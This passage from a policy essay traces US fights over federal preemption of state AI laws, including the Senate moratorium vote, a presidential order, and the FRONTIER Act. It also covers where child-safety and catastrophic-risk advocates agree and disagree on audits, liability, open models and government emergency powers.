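Supporters of the moratorium then offered an exemption for child-safety laws, which could have split the coalition. But a state would have had to show that such a law placed no "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that this condition would endanger the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. The group offered to put journalists in touch with bereaved parents and referred the journalists to an analysis of the exemption's weaknesses by the Institute for Law & AI, whose staff also work on catastrophic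 risk.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The coalition was only partly responsible, because 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the moratorium and many Republicans dislike federal limits on states. But the coalition helped keep the child-safety exemption from looking like a reasonable compromise.

That November, Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws, this time for the annual defence bill, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. More than 250 organisations objected, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). So did 36 attorneys general, who stressed scams, deepfakes and harm to children and the elderly (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). Congress again left the ban out.

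Opponents also cited public opinion. Matsui (2025), a member of Congress, quoted a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. But people who want such rules might still prefer a single national set.

### The president tries without Congress

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI laws than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

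EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC said the commission lacked that power too.

By June, states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But legal threats can influence states even without a court victory. Colorado weakened its law while the lawsuits were pending, though local lobbying may also have contributed.

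In June 2026 the White House also offered to support several federal bills in return for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*). They included a bill against AI copies of people's voices and faces, national age checks, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which campaigners had wanted for years. Free-speech groups objected. The offer was a cleverer challenge to the coalition than a plain moratorium, because it included something child-safety groups wanted but nothing for existential-risk groups. Congress had not passed the deal by early December.

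### A federal law that both sides might accept

When members of Congress began drafting duties for frontier developers, the groups had to decide how much they valued a federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered public safety reports, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent checks on developers, but would have restricted state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026)).

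People in both communities criticised the draft. One safety group said it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child-safety and civil-rights laws for nothing (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

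If Congress required incident reports within 15 days and made that deadline a ceiling on state rules, New York could no longer demand them within 72 hours. If the deadline were a floor, New York could keep its faster one, and the 15-day deadline would apply in states with no rule.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. This won over some critics, including Nat Purser, who had worried about the first draft but called the new one "the strongest AI safety proposal to date" in a statement collected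 by Capitol Releases.

On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed that federal law set a minimum standard. That would remove many state campaigners' main objection, but someone would have to decide which rule is more protective if, for example, a state demanded faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. The bill was still with House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

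In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block models it judged unsafe, and override state laws. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. This is a small example of the distraction argument in reverse, since work on a present harm took time from work on a catastrophic one.

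Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. It could also test the alliance, since groups that agreed on blocking Republican proposals will have a better chance of getting their own laws passed.

### Working together on chatbots

Americans for Responsible Innovation works on both agendas. It welcomed the US institute's continued testing of models for security risks, fought the moratorium alongside parents, and now wants a duty of care for chatbot companies. To support that proposal, it pointed out that AI companies had kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. Existential-risk campaigners make the same complaint about voluntary promises to pause development.

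ChatGPT's designation under the DSA brought together another mixed group. For its webinar *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an online-harm group, planned to present its research on chatbots on 14 September 2026. A discussion would follow with European Commission officials and analysts from The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations, two think tanks that work on advanced AI. Taking part in a webinar doesn't commit anyone to a joint demand, but the combination was sensible because OpenAI will have to assess the risks of a service that raises both kinds of concern.

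### Shared tools and where agreement ends

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that groups can build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators without settling their deeper disagreements. This worked against the moratorium because the groups only had to agree that states should keep their powers. It works less well when legislators ask what an audit should test or who may read the results.

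Both sides want audits, but the *Gender Shades* audits worked partly because Joy Buolamwini and her colleagues published the results and named the companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would assess developers and give their reports to the government. PolicyRisk (2026) explains that the public could not obtain those reports through freedom-of-information requests, and that the organisations would have broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they had assessed. The need to keep dangerous methods secret doesn't justify hiding whether a company passed its assessment.

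SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act itself. An employee who discovers that a chatbot encourages children to hurt themselves would usually have to rely on other laws. Existential-risk researchers would lose nothing if the protection were extended to reports of any serious harm.

Both camps could also use liability. The Senate negotiators want a duty of care for catastrophes, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants one for harm to minors, and Congress could pass both. The risk for child-safety groups is that companies accept the first duty, which may never lead to a lawsuit, in return for escaping state laws under which families could sue now.

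Open models divide people differently. Someone worried about biological weapons may want to prevent the release of open models, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Accountability researchers value open models because they can inspect them without a company's permission. But many online-harm campaigners side with those worried about weapons, since offenders can make abuse images on their own computers with no company watching. Britain's plan to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images avoids some of this conflict, because it doesn't restrict general-purpose open models.

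The hardest disagreement is over government power. To stop a catastrophic model, a government needs the authority to overrule a company quickly, but it could misuse that authority, for instance to punish a company whose chatbot offends the president. AI Now already distrusts the links between AI companies and the military. Under the FRONTIER Act, ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, but the bill includes safeguards against misuse. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, a federal court could review the decision, and Congress would receive every order. These safeguards should reassure companies with the legal resources to use them, but they give no comparable role to the workers and communities who asked for an equal seat in 2023.
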